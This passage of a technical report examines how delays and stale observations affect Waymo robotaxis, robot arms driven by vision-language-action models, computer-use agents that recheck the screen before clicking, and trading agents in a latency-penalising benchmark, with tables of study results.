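By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can act sooner. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

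Marking a region as dark addresses the cause of the backlog by reducing the number of requests. In the earlier example, removing half of the 30 requests a minute would bring demand below what staff can handle. But one mistake now affects many cars. If power has returned at some intersections while the region is still marked as dark, every car there has misleading information.

Waymo also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training, created a system for prioritising problems, and arranged to keep a line to the city open during large events. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond. California rules in force since July 2026 require companies to respond to emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from a closed-off emergency area within two minutes.

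No public evidence yet shows how the new software performs in another large blackout. Other disruptions have continued to stop several cars at once. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car forced an ambulance to change its route, and firefighters reported up to five more in the way. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in the city ran out of charge in July and blocked traffic for hours. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped in any of these cases, because the cars had not stopped for dark signals.

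## Robot arms that keep moving while the model computes

A robot arm controlled by a large AI model typically faces delays of a few hundredths to a few tenths of a second, far shorter than the minutes Waymo's cars spent waiting for an answer. These delays still matter because the arm is usually moving. By the time the model has computed the next movements, the arm is no longer where the camera image showed it, and other objects may have moved too.

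### Action chunks

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. The models in this section don't write out any reasoning, so their deliberation delay is the time they need to compute.

Computing usually takes longer than a single small movement, so the model outputs a short sequence of movements at once, called an *action chunk*. For example, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, or one second of motion. The robot typically carries out the first 25 or so, then switches to a new chunk based on a newer image. Running more of each chunk makes the motion smoother, but the robot goes longer without using new camera images.

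The robot can pause between chunks of actions while the model computes. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that pausing slows the work and makes the arm move differently from the examples the model learned from. Pausing doesn't work for a robot that is balancing something or catching a ball.

Pausing to compute also slows the robot's reactions. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculated the longest a robot could take to respond to a change. In the worst case, the change happens just after the camera captures an image. A robot that pauses has to finish computing from that image, carry out the whole chunk of actions and compute again before it can respond. With a 29-millisecond computation and a half-second chunk, that takes 559 milliseconds. A robot that keeps moving and starts each computation as soon as the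 last one ends can respond after two computations, or 59 milliseconds.

Most of that difference comes from the half-second of movement without new images. If a pausing robot ran only five movements per chunk, its worst case would fall to about 159 milliseconds, but it would stand still for nearly a quarter of the time.

The alternative is *asynchronous inference*, where the robot continues with its old chunk while the model computes the next one. Switching chunks is difficult when the two follow different paths. For example, the old chunk might move the hand over an obstacle, while the new one, computed from an image taken before the switch, moves it underneath. Either path would work, but switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two can send it into the obstacle.

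### Measuring delay in control steps

Engineers measure the delay in *control steps*, the short, equal intervals at which the robot receives a new movement command. If δ is the latency, meaning the time from capturing an image to receiving the chunk computed from it, and Δt is the length of a step, the delay is

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The latency includes any time spent sending data over a network.

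*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimated the latency of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on different hardware. Agouzoul's May 2026 comparison, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, converted these estimates into steps for a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The last column below adds how far a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels during each delay.

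| Where the model runs | Estimated latency | Delay in steps | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentre chip next to the robot | 3.2 ms | 0 | 0.2 cm |
| High-end gaming chip next to the robot | 31.1 ms | 1 | 1.6 cm |
| Computer built into the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 | 2.6 cm |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 | 3.7 cm |
| Distant server over 4G and a slow connection | 273.4 ms | 13 | 14 cm |

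With the slow cloud connection, the hand is about 14 centimetres from its position in the image by the time the new chunk arrives, which is more than enough to miss a cup or knock it over.

These latencies are optimistic because Jiang and colleagues calculated them from the speed of the hardware and assumed ideal software. In their check, a carefully optimised program reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Ordinary software can be much slower. Agouzoul measured 405 milliseconds for SmolVLA, a smaller model, on an older gaming chip with no network. At 50 steps a second, that is a delay of 20 steps.

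Each movement relies on an observation at least as old as the delay. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leave No Observation Behind* that by the last movement the robot takes from a chunk, the image can be as old as the delay plus the number of movements it runs from that chunk. With a 13-step delay and 25 movements per chunk, that is up to 38 steps, or about three-quarters of a second.

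### Fitting the new chunk to the old one

Black and colleagues' *real-time chunking* makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. While the arm is moving, the software captures an image and starts computing the new chunk. It uses the longest of the last few delays as its estimate for this one. If that estimate is four steps, the arm should carry out four more movements from the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the software fixes those four as the start of the new chunk.

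The model then generates the remaining movements to fit the fixed ones. It starts with random numbers and refines them into movements over several rounds. In each round, the software pulls the draft towards the old plan, most strongly for the fixed movements and less for later ones. In a chunk of 16 movements, for example, the first four are fixed, the next seven follow the old plan less and less closely, and the last five are entirely new. Image-editing software uses a similar technique, called inpainting, to fill in a missing part of a picture.

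Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in 480 trials of six tasks, which included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They also added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds. With real-time chunking, the robot worked just as quickly with the added delay as without it, while the pausing robot slowed down steadily as the delay grew. Averaging old and new chunks failed altogether under the added delay, because the arms shook so much that the robot's protective stop halted them.

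But the arm can't change the fixed movements in response to anything new, so if somebody moves the cup during those four steps, it continues on the old plan. The tests could reveal little of this problem because the objects mostly stayed still unless the robot moved them. The method's extra computation also raised the model's own latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

A later version, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), avoids the extra computation by training the model to handle delays. The researchers simulated a random delay in each training example, gave the model the correct movements for that delay, and trained it to produce only the ones that follow. When the robot runs, the model receives the movements already under way and continues from them.

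In simulation, the new method worked better than the original at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two methods performed about equally well, but the new one had an average latency of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the old one. However, developers have to choose a range of delays before training, when they may not know what hardware or network the robot will use.

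### Predicting where the arm will be

Tang and colleagues' method, VLASH, corrects for the robot's own movement. The arm's movements while the model computes are already planned, so the software adds them to the current position. If the hand is at 10 centimetres and the next two movements will take it 2 and 3 centimetres further, the software gives the model a hand position of 15 centimetres. The model then plans from where the hand will be when the new chunk starts.

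Changing the reported position was not enough, because existing models made little use of it and relied mostly on the images. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the same image paired with several later positions, each with the movements that followed it. The model then had to use the position to predict the right movements.

With this method, a robot returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves, compared with none using pausing, real-time chunking or simple asynchronous inference. The method does not predict where the ball will be, so the model still works from an old image. Much of the robot's success therefore depends on a short delay, and the result is weak evidence of how it would play over a slow cloud connection.

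Sendai and colleagues added a small second model that runs at every control step, compares the latest image with the planned movement and adjusts that movement. This is the only one of the four remedies that uses images captured after the main model has started computing, so it can correct for a cup that moves in the meantime. On the hardware Agouzoul used, one correction took about 7 milliseconds, well within a 20-millisecond step.

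### How the remedies compare

Each method's inventors reported good results, but with different models, tasks and software. Agouzoul ran all four methods in the same software, along with a simple baseline that switches to each new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The first tests used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, with ten fast-moving tasks such as throwing and catching. Each result came from 2,048 runs per task. With chunks of 16 movements and a delay of eight steps, the baseline succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs, while the correction model from Sendai and colleagues succeeded in more than 90%. In tests with longer chunks and delays of up to 15 steps, real-time chunking was barely better than the baseline at the longest delays.

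The second set used LIBERO, a simulator in which an arm moves household objects. SmolVLA controlled the arm in 40 tasks, each run ten times at every delay. The table gives approximate success rates, with ranges where Agouzoul trained versions of a method on different delays.

| Method | No delay | 20-step delay | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching at once (baseline) | 61% | 10–12% | Falls fastest as delay grows |
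| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% | Close to the baseline beyond 8 steps |
| Training with simulated delay | 57–60% | 25–33% | Loses much of its success at long delays |
| Predicting the arm's position | 57–61% | 49–56% | Weaker at long delays if trained only on short ones |
| Correcting every step | 70% | 58% | Leads from 4 steps, but slips at 20 |

The method that performed best with no delay was therefore one of the worst with a delay of 20 steps. As the delay grows, real-time chunking has to fit the rest of the chunk to more fixed movements, and Agouzoul suggests that the approximation it uses for this becomes less accurate.

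Predicting the arm's position still worked well at long delays if the training had covered them. But in Kinetix, success at short delays was nearly 10 percentage points lower after training on delays of up to 15 steps than after training on delays of up to four. Training with simulated delay was much less sensitive to the range of training delays in Kinetix, though its success rate fell a lot in LIBERO.

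The LIBERO result for predicting the arm's position is probably too favourable. In LIBERO, the software could not calculate the arm's future position from its planned movements, so Agouzoul supplied the true position from recorded demonstrations. A real robot would not have that information.

Each LIBERO success rate comes from 400 runs, so its margin of error is up to about 5 percentage points. At 20 steps, correcting every step (58%) and the best version of predicting the arm's position (56%) are therefore too close to tell which is better. Correcting every step also had an advantage when the model answered instantly, because it used fresh images while the arm carried out all 50 movements of each chunk.

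Agouzoul kept the delay constant within each test, whereas real delays vary with the network and the load on the hardware. He also took each method's settings from its original paper without adjusting them. The results support choosing a method by the expected delay and chunk length, but a developer would still need to test that choice on the actual robot.

### Predicting the scene before the action is final

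Some newer models, called *world-action models*, generate the robot's next movements together with a short video predicting how the scene will change. They refine both from random noise in rounds, but the movements need fewer rounds than the video. In X-WAM, the movements are final after 10 rounds, when the video has completed only 10 of its 50. The robot's movements are therefore fixed while the predicted video that should inform them is still blurry.

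In *ReSync* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), the model refines the video and the movements together for seven rounds, then holds the movements fixed and refines only the video for 24 more. It refines both together again for the last three rounds, so that it can adjust the movements to the updated video. The video goes through 34 rounds in total instead of 10.

In 960 simulated runs of kitchen tasks, ReSync raised the success rate from 80.3% to 84.8%. The researchers also tested five other ways to use the same amount of computation, such as refining the movements for longer or generating more candidates to choose from, and these reached between 80.5% and 82.9%. The best of them sharpened the video at the start, when the movements were still mostly noise. ReSync's lead over it was only just larger than chance could explain.

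Success dropped sharply when the extra video rounds came with only one or two rounds left for the movements. A better prediction helped only if it arrived while the action could still change. Russell and Wefald's rule implies this, since a computation that can no longer affect the action has no value.

"Late" here refers to the order of the computation, and the study did not test lateness in real time. ReSync increased the time for one decision from 2.7 to 9.0 seconds on a datacentre chip, but the simulator waited for the answer, so the extra six seconds could not lower the success rate. If an object moved in that time, the robot would be acting on a stale observation, however sharp the video. In a small trial, a real robot succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with the method and 19 without it, but there were too few attempts to show a difference.

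### Collisions and contact force

The studies of these remedies measured task success and sometimes speed, but not collisions or how hard the robot pressed on things. A robot that misses a cup and one that sweeps it off the table both count as failures, and a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the right cup can count as a success.

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, did measure physical harm. They ran π0.5 in 4,000 simulated trials, with delays of up to 400 milliseconds and the main camera turned by up to 60 degrees from its training position. They counted a safety violation whenever the robot moved an object unrelated to the task by more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms.

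| Camera position | Violations, no delay | Violations, 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points with the familiar view and 37 with the turned camera. A developer who tested the delay only with the familiar view, and the turned camera only on fast hardware, would have missed most of the danger.

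Liu and Thapa Magar explain this with a safety margin. Suppose the arm normally passes a bowl with 5 centimetres to spare. If the turned camera causes an error of 3 centimetres and the delay causes another 3, the arm clears the bowl with either error alone but hits it with both. In one of their trials, the arm worked safely under each condition separately, but with both it knocked an unrelated bowl 19 centimetres and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

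The delay also made failures more harmful. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the share of failed runs that involved a violation rose from 44% with no delay to 62% with a 400-millisecond delay. But these trials used one model in simulation with simple asynchronous inference, so they do not show whether any of the remedies would have prevented the collisions.

In this study, at most 5% of runs under any condition completed the task but involved a violation. The share was much higher in *SafeStage* (2026), which tested four models on tasks with a safety requirement, such as dealing with a stacked object before moving the one beneath it. The robots completed the task in 34% of runs but did so safely in only 10%. The share of unsafe runs counted as successes therefore depends heavily on the task.

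### Safety checks that run separately

A separate safety stop monitors readings such as speed or force and halts the arm when they pass a limit, without waiting for the model. In the tests by Black and colleagues, the protective stop ended both the violent shaking and the attempt at the task. It protects against some effects of a late or bad movement but doesn't help produce a better one.

Stopping as a fallback also has risks, as it did for Waymo's cars. An arm above an empty table can usually stop safely, but one that freezes while pressing on someone's hand may keep pressing, and one that stops while pouring hot water may keep pouring.

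Other checks change a dangerous movement before the arm makes it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts each movement to keep the arm away from everything except its target. The calculation takes about 11 milliseconds, compared with 243 for the model to compute a chunk. Finding the objects in the camera image takes longer, bringing the total to about 49 milliseconds. This just fits within a control step at 20 steps a second (50 milliseconds), but not at 50 steps a second (20 milliseconds).

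A quick check is less reliable when the hazard comes from the side or rear. In simulations of mobile robots moving among people, *EvoPlan* (2026) tested a check that blocks forward movement when a collision is likely. The check reduced collisions with people in front of the robot by at least 82%. For people who crossed the robot's path from the side or rear, it reduced collisions by 35% with one control system and 76% with another.

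Developers can also check whether the plan is still valid, much as a computer-use agent can recheck the screen before it clicks. CheckVLA, one of the methods surveyed in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), predicts how the camera image should change as the robot moves. If the real image differs too much, the software repairs the rest of the chunk. The check continues throughout the movement, so it can catch a displaced object before the arm reaches it.

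General vision-language models are poor at detecting and predicting collisions. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested three of them on recognising contact between a robot and its surroundings and on warning of an imminent collision. The best score on either task was 56%, with every type of situation weighted equally.

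## Computer-use agents: the screen changes between looking and clicking

A computer-use agent operates software, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It takes a screenshot, reasons about what to do, clicks or types, waits a moment and takes another screenshot. A robot arm typically copes with delays of tenths of a second, but a computer-use agent often takes several seconds to make a single click. In that time a pop-up can open, a price can change or a login code can expire.

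### An old software fault

Many of these agents specify a click as a position on the screen, for example 640 pixels from the left and 378 from the top. The click goes to whatever is at that point when it arrives. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that most existing agents rely on one screenshot after each action, so they can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between screenshots.

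Software engineers call this kind of fault *time-of-check to time-of-use*. A program checks a condition, then acts on the result after something has changed. In the textbook case, a program checks that it may open a file, but by the time it opens the file by name, a different file has that name. Operating systems let the program prevent this by keeping hold of the file itself instead of its name, or by checking and opening the file in one indivisible operation. Some agents can use a version of the first remedy on a web page, but browsers have no general way to freeze a page while an agent checks and clicks.

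Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, state when a change matters. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and s₂ its state when the agent carries out action a. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to in state s. The fault occurs when

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to a different target or value. If only a clock in the corner has changed, the click still does what the agent intended.

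Their example from ordinary browsing is the Forbes homepage. After the page loads, the agent chooses where to click to continue reading. While it reasons, an advertisement loads and covers part of that area, so the click lands on the advertisement and opens the advertiser's page. A person would probably have seen the advertisement appear and avoided it.

A dishonest website could make such changes on purpose, and much of this research comes from computer security. But ordinary pages also change often enough to cause the problem by accident.

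### How long the agent is not looking

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the observation-to-action gap of an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The agent worked on ten tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks that includes managing files, running commands and using a browser. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

With only ten tasks and so much variation between them, the true average for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 9 seconds. The same model averaged about 4 seconds on a simple checkout page. The figures also come from one model on one computer, and other models will be faster or slower. Even so, the gap lasts for seconds, and a new window can appear in a small fraction of a second.

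It is harder to say how often a change in that gap matters. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on 100 OSWorld tasks and classed about 17% of their actions as stale. That figure probably overstates the danger, because they inferred staleness from screen changes, many of which are harmless. Their monitoring tool, which cancels a click if its target is no longer valid, cancelled only about three clicks per 100 tasks.

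Programs that wait for the agent can hide the fault completely. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built small tasks that could either pause while the agent reasoned or keep running. In one task, the agent had to click a balloon drifting across the screen at 8 pixels a second. The agent always succeeded when the balloon paused and never when it kept moving, even though the clicks arrived before the deadline. The agent correctly chose where to click based on its screenshot, but the balloon had moved away by the time the click arrived.

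### Layout, data and expiring state

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to test what agents do when a page changes while they plan. It has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule, and the researchers added five cases on real websites, including the rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon. They tested ten open-source agents on three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example | Agents that failed |
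|---|---|---|
| Layout | An advertisement loads where the item to buy was, and pushes the item down the page | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes act on a named element of the page, such as a particular link, instead of a position on the screen. If the link moves, the click still goes to it. If the link disappears, the action usually fails without clicking anything else. Another agent, Midscene, also reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every layout case.

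Naming the element does not help when the data change. The "Buy" button still works, but the purchase now costs $200 more. It doesn't help with expiry either. A slow agent can request one login code after another and reason for so long that each expires before it is used.

These results show what an agent does when a page changes at a bad moment, not how often that happens in normal use. The purpose-built pages were designed to change while the agent was planning. On a page that changes once an hour, the same agent would rarely act on a stale observation.

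### Gaps between tool calls

An agent can have the same problem without using a screen. Many agents work through *tool calls*, which are direct requests to other software, such as "list today's meetings" or "send this payment". An agent might check that a calendar slot is free and then book it, unaware that somebody else took the slot while the agent was reasoning.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) checked 66 multi-step tasks by hand to see whether a later call assumed that something read by an earlier call had not changed. The tasks covered banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In 56 of them, they found a possible gap between the two calls when a change could go unnoticed. The figure describes how the tasks are structured, not how many went wrong, and other people might have labelled some tasks differently.

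One remedy is to combine the check and the action in a single tool, so that the model doesn't reason between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. It works when the agent can decide in advance, for example to book a slot if it is free, but not when the agent has to read a contract before deciding whether to sign it.

### The pre-action recheck

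Warning the agent about the problem does little. Jiang and colleagues instructed one agent to be careful about page changes, and it failed as often as before. Lilienthal and Hong reworded each task to discourage plans with a gap, but this only reduced such plans from 55 to 53. A warning gives the model no new information about the page after the model starts reasoning.

A pre-action recheck looks for changes to the page just before the click. In Jiang and colleagues' version, a small program inside the browser records changes while the agent plans. It logs elements that appear, disappear or change size, new text, and buttons that become disabled, but ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. When the agent has chosen an action, the software checks the log. If the log is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and notifies the user that the page has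 changed.

With this recheck added, an agent that had failed all 14 test cases no longer acted on a changed page in any of them, over ten runs of each case. The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. However, the test counted only wrong actions and didn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks. If the software cancels a login attempt because the code has expired, the agent has avoided a mistake but still hasn't logged in.

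The recheck doesn't shorten the agent's reasoning, but it moves the last look at the page from before the reasoning to after it. In this case, that cuts the gap between the last look and the click to about 0.13 seconds. If the chance of a change that matters is 2% each second, as in the worked example near the start of the report, a gap of 6.5 seconds gives about a 12% chance of acting on a stale observation. With a recheck that catches every change up to the moment it runs, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The page still changes during about 12% of the agent's decisions, but the agent detects nearly all of those changes before it acts.

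The recheck only works if it is quick. Xu estimates that asking a language model to look at the screen again would take about 5 seconds, so the page could change during the check.

Xu's own recheck works on the whole desktop. It takes a new screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the agent used. It cancels the click if the small square around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a window with a title such as "warning" has opened. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. Xu found no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

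Comparing screenshots won't detect that a button now does something different if it still looks the same. A monitor inside the browser can catch some of those changes because it reads the page's structure, but it cannot detect another program's window covering the page. An agent that switches between a browser and other programs would need both methods.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that, in addition to the recheck, an agent look at the result after acting and go back if something went wrong. This check needs another call to the model, which takes time and can itself give a wrong answer. It also helps little with actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment.

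### A purchase during which the price changes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600, as in one of the DynWeb cases. The agent takes a screenshot that shows a price of $500 and reasons for six seconds. Four seconds in, the price rises to $700.

If the agent doesn't recheck the screen, it clicks "Buy" after six seconds and the user pays $700. The agent reasoned correctly from the $500 price it had seen, which was below the limit.

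With a recheck, the software reads the page again after six seconds, finds the new price and cancels the click. The agent can then report that the ticket has become too expensive, and the user has lost six seconds but no money.

The simplest recheck cancels the purchase if anything on the page has changed. A more selective one tests only the condition the purchase depends on, in this case that the price is still $600 or less. The table compares the two rechecks for four possible changes during the six seconds.

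| Change | No recheck | Cancel if anything changed | Cancel if price is above $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises to $700 | Pays $700 | Cancels | Cancels |
| Price rises to $520 | Pays $520 | Cancels needlessly | Pays $520 |
| An advertisement refreshes | Pays $500 | Cancels needlessly | Pays $500 |
| The ticket becomes non-refundable | Buys it | Cancels | Buys it |

The selective recheck avoids needless cancellations, but it misses the change to the refund terms because nobody listed those terms as a condition. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for database operations, such as restarting a job or changing who has access to a file. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a recheck that reacted to any change blocked every operation, one that reacted only to changes in the relevant record blocked 80%, and a selective recheck that tested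 the stated safety conditions blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe operation that the stated conditions covered, but the selective recheck missed all five added hazards that those conditions did not cover.

A developer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. For a large payment, it makes sense to list many conditions, such as the price, seller, quantity, date and refund terms, and accept some needless cancellations. For opening a news article, it is enough to check that the link is still there.

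The price could still change in the last 0.13 seconds, between the recheck and the click. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when a change always falls in that interval. A program that checked the database and then wrote to it in a separate step made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program that never checked. The selective recheck avoided this because the database tested the conditions and made the change in a single operation. A shop could do the same by accepting an order to buy "at no more than $600" and testing the price as it takes the payment. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers offer a click that goes through only if a stated condition still holds.

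### When the page never stops changing

After the software cancels a click, the agent can take a new screenshot and reason again. But that takes another six seconds, during which the page may change again. On a page that changes constantly, the agent can keep replanning and never act.

This gets worse quickly as changes become more frequent. Suppose that changes that trigger the recheck come at random, on average once every m seconds, and that the agent reasons for T seconds per attempt. The chance of getting through one attempt without a change is e^(−T/m), so the agent needs e^(T/m) attempts on average. With six seconds of reasoning, it needs about 1.1 attempts if changes come every minute on average, 2.7 attempts (about 16 seconds in total) if they come every six seconds, and about 20 attempts (two minutes) if they come every two seconds. If the page instead refreshes exactly every five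 seconds, every six-second attempt includes a refresh, so the agent never acts.

Shorter reasoning helps a lot because T is in the exponent. With a change every two seconds, cutting the reasoning time from six seconds to two reduces the total time from about two minutes to about five seconds. Fast mode can be the better choice on a busy page, even if its answers are somewhat less reliable. A more selective recheck also helps, because fewer changes trigger it.

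Chen and Wang compared three ways to respond to a screen change. The agent could keep its original action, restart its reasoning with a new screenshot, or keep the decision and update only a detail, such as the click position. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change during the reasoning | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
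| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the balloon kept drifting slowly, the original click would always have hit it, but the second round of reasoning took so long that the new click always missed. Restarting more than doubled the response time on some tasks, whereas an update took about a thousandth of a second.

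An update can change where the agent clicks or what it types, but not what it is trying to do. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reversed while the agent was reasoning, so the agent needed a new decision, not just a new place to click. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update procedure for each kind of task. A general-purpose agent would need a way to work out which details can change safely.

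Xu's recheck can also cause needless replanning. Su and colleagues tested it on 49 tasks from *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026), which involve constantly changing web pages such as live dashboards and games. With the recheck, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% for a large model and from 34.7% to 32.0% for a smaller one. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels does not distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affects the click. On OSWorld tasks, where the screen changes less, the recheck did not reduce success, but it made the agents discard 15 to 26 seconds of reasoning per task.

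The drop in success on the changing pages is weak evidence on its own. Su and colleagues were comparing Xu's method with their own rival tool, and their results varied a lot between runs. An agent with no recheck scored 39.5% in one set of runs and 33.3% in another that used slightly different software.

Their tool, NightWatch, uses a small model to watch the screen while the large one reasons. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog box has appeared or whether the target of the click is still there. If something important changes early on, NightWatch stops the reasoning so the agent doesn't keep working from an outdated page. It also rechecks the target just before the click. In one colour-matching game, the colours changed places during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to choose one. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent's next click was correct.

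On the changing web pages, NightWatch raised the large model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, though the results varied enough that the rise could be due to chance. It made no difference to the smaller model's success rate. The effect on individual clicks is clearer. When Su and colleagues removed the recheck before the click, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. NightWatch wasted 2.5 to 4.5 seconds of reasoning per OSWorld task, less than Xu's recheck did.

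NightWatch cancels at most two clicks per step, which prevents endless replanning. Any such limit needs a sensible fallback for when the agent reaches it. The agent should usually stop and ask the user before making a payment, but it can go ahead with a harmless click and check the result.

If the screen changes faster than the agent can produce an answer, restarting cannot help, because each new answer is out of date by the time it is ready. The agent has to reason faster, or decide only what to click and let fast software locate the target just before clicking.

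## Trading agents: when a slower, better decision earns less

A trading agent decides when to buy and sell shares or other assets, usually based on recent prices and news. Like the computer-use agent buying a plane ticket, it can act on a price that changed while it was reasoning. On an exchange, other traders also compete for the same prices, so an agent can analyse the news correctly and still lose money because somebody else acted on it first.

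### How a late order loses money

An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell each share. If the cheapest offer to sell is $100.02 and news raises the share's value to about $100.50, the first trader to respond can buy at $100.02 and gain about 48 cents a share. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so a trader who responds a moment later finds that offer gone and has to pay more or give up.

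The seller loses the same 48 cents. The offer is now a *stale price*, which no longer reflects what the share is worth, and it stays open until the seller cancels it. This creates a race, because the sale stands if a buyer's order reaches the exchange before the cancellation. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted such races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that included failed attempts to buy and to cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, and these races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume.

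A late buyer can protect itself with a *limit order*, an instruction to the exchange to trade only at a stated price or better. The exchange checks the price before trading, so if the good price has gone, the buyer loses only the opportunity. A seller with a standing offer has no such protection, because anyone may accept the price until the seller withdraws the offer.

### A benchmark that penalises delay

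Most tests score an agent's action against the situation the agent observed. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, score it against the situation when the action arrives:

r = Σₜ R(a₍ₜ₊Δₜ₎ | E₍ₜ₊Δₜ₎)

Here t is the time of an observation, Δₜ is how long the model takes to respond, a is the action, and E is the state of the environment when the action arrives. R is the reward for that action in that state, and r is the total reward over all decisions.

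Kang and colleagues built HFTBench, a trading simulator that replays historical prices at one-second intervals and gives every agent the same information. When the gap between the buying and selling prices passes a threshold, the agents start computing a decision. The simulator ranks them by response time and gives faster agents better prices. This advantage shrinks linearly as the delay grows.

The researchers used Nvidia and Amazon share data from a single day, 5 August 2024. Each agent started with $10,000, the threshold was 2%, and the window between decisions was one minute.

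### Buying speed with lower precision

Kang and colleagues varied the response time by using versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Smaller models respond faster but usually make worse decisions. The researchers also varied the *numerical precision*, the number of bits used to store each number in the calculation. Going from 16 bits to 8 can make a model up to twice as fast with almost no loss of quality. Going down to 4 bits can make it up to four times as fast, but often ruins its answers.

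Their method, FPX, mixes 8-bit and 4-bit calculations. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and some tolerate rough arithmetic better than others. For each layer l, FPX measures

εₗ = ‖Aₗ(16 bits) − Aₗ(4 bits)‖ / ‖Aₗ(16 bits)‖

where A is the layer's output and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers. An error of 0.1 means that the change in the output is a tenth as large as the output itself. FPX switches the layers with the smallest errors to 4 bits and leaves the rest at 8. The developer chooses what share to switch, and Kang and colleagues tried shares in steps of 10%.

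| Parameters | Average bits | Response time | Yield for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 (FPX) | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 (FPX) | 386 ms | −7.3% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that delay reduced earnings in this simulator. At 8 bits, the model made decisions of nearly the same quality as at 16, but it answered half a second sooner and earned about 6 percentage points more.

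Switching 20% of the large model's layers to 4 bits gave the best result. Switching 40% cut the response time further, to 623 milliseconds, but halved the yield to 12.9%. At 60% or more, the model stopped working properly and the yield was zero.

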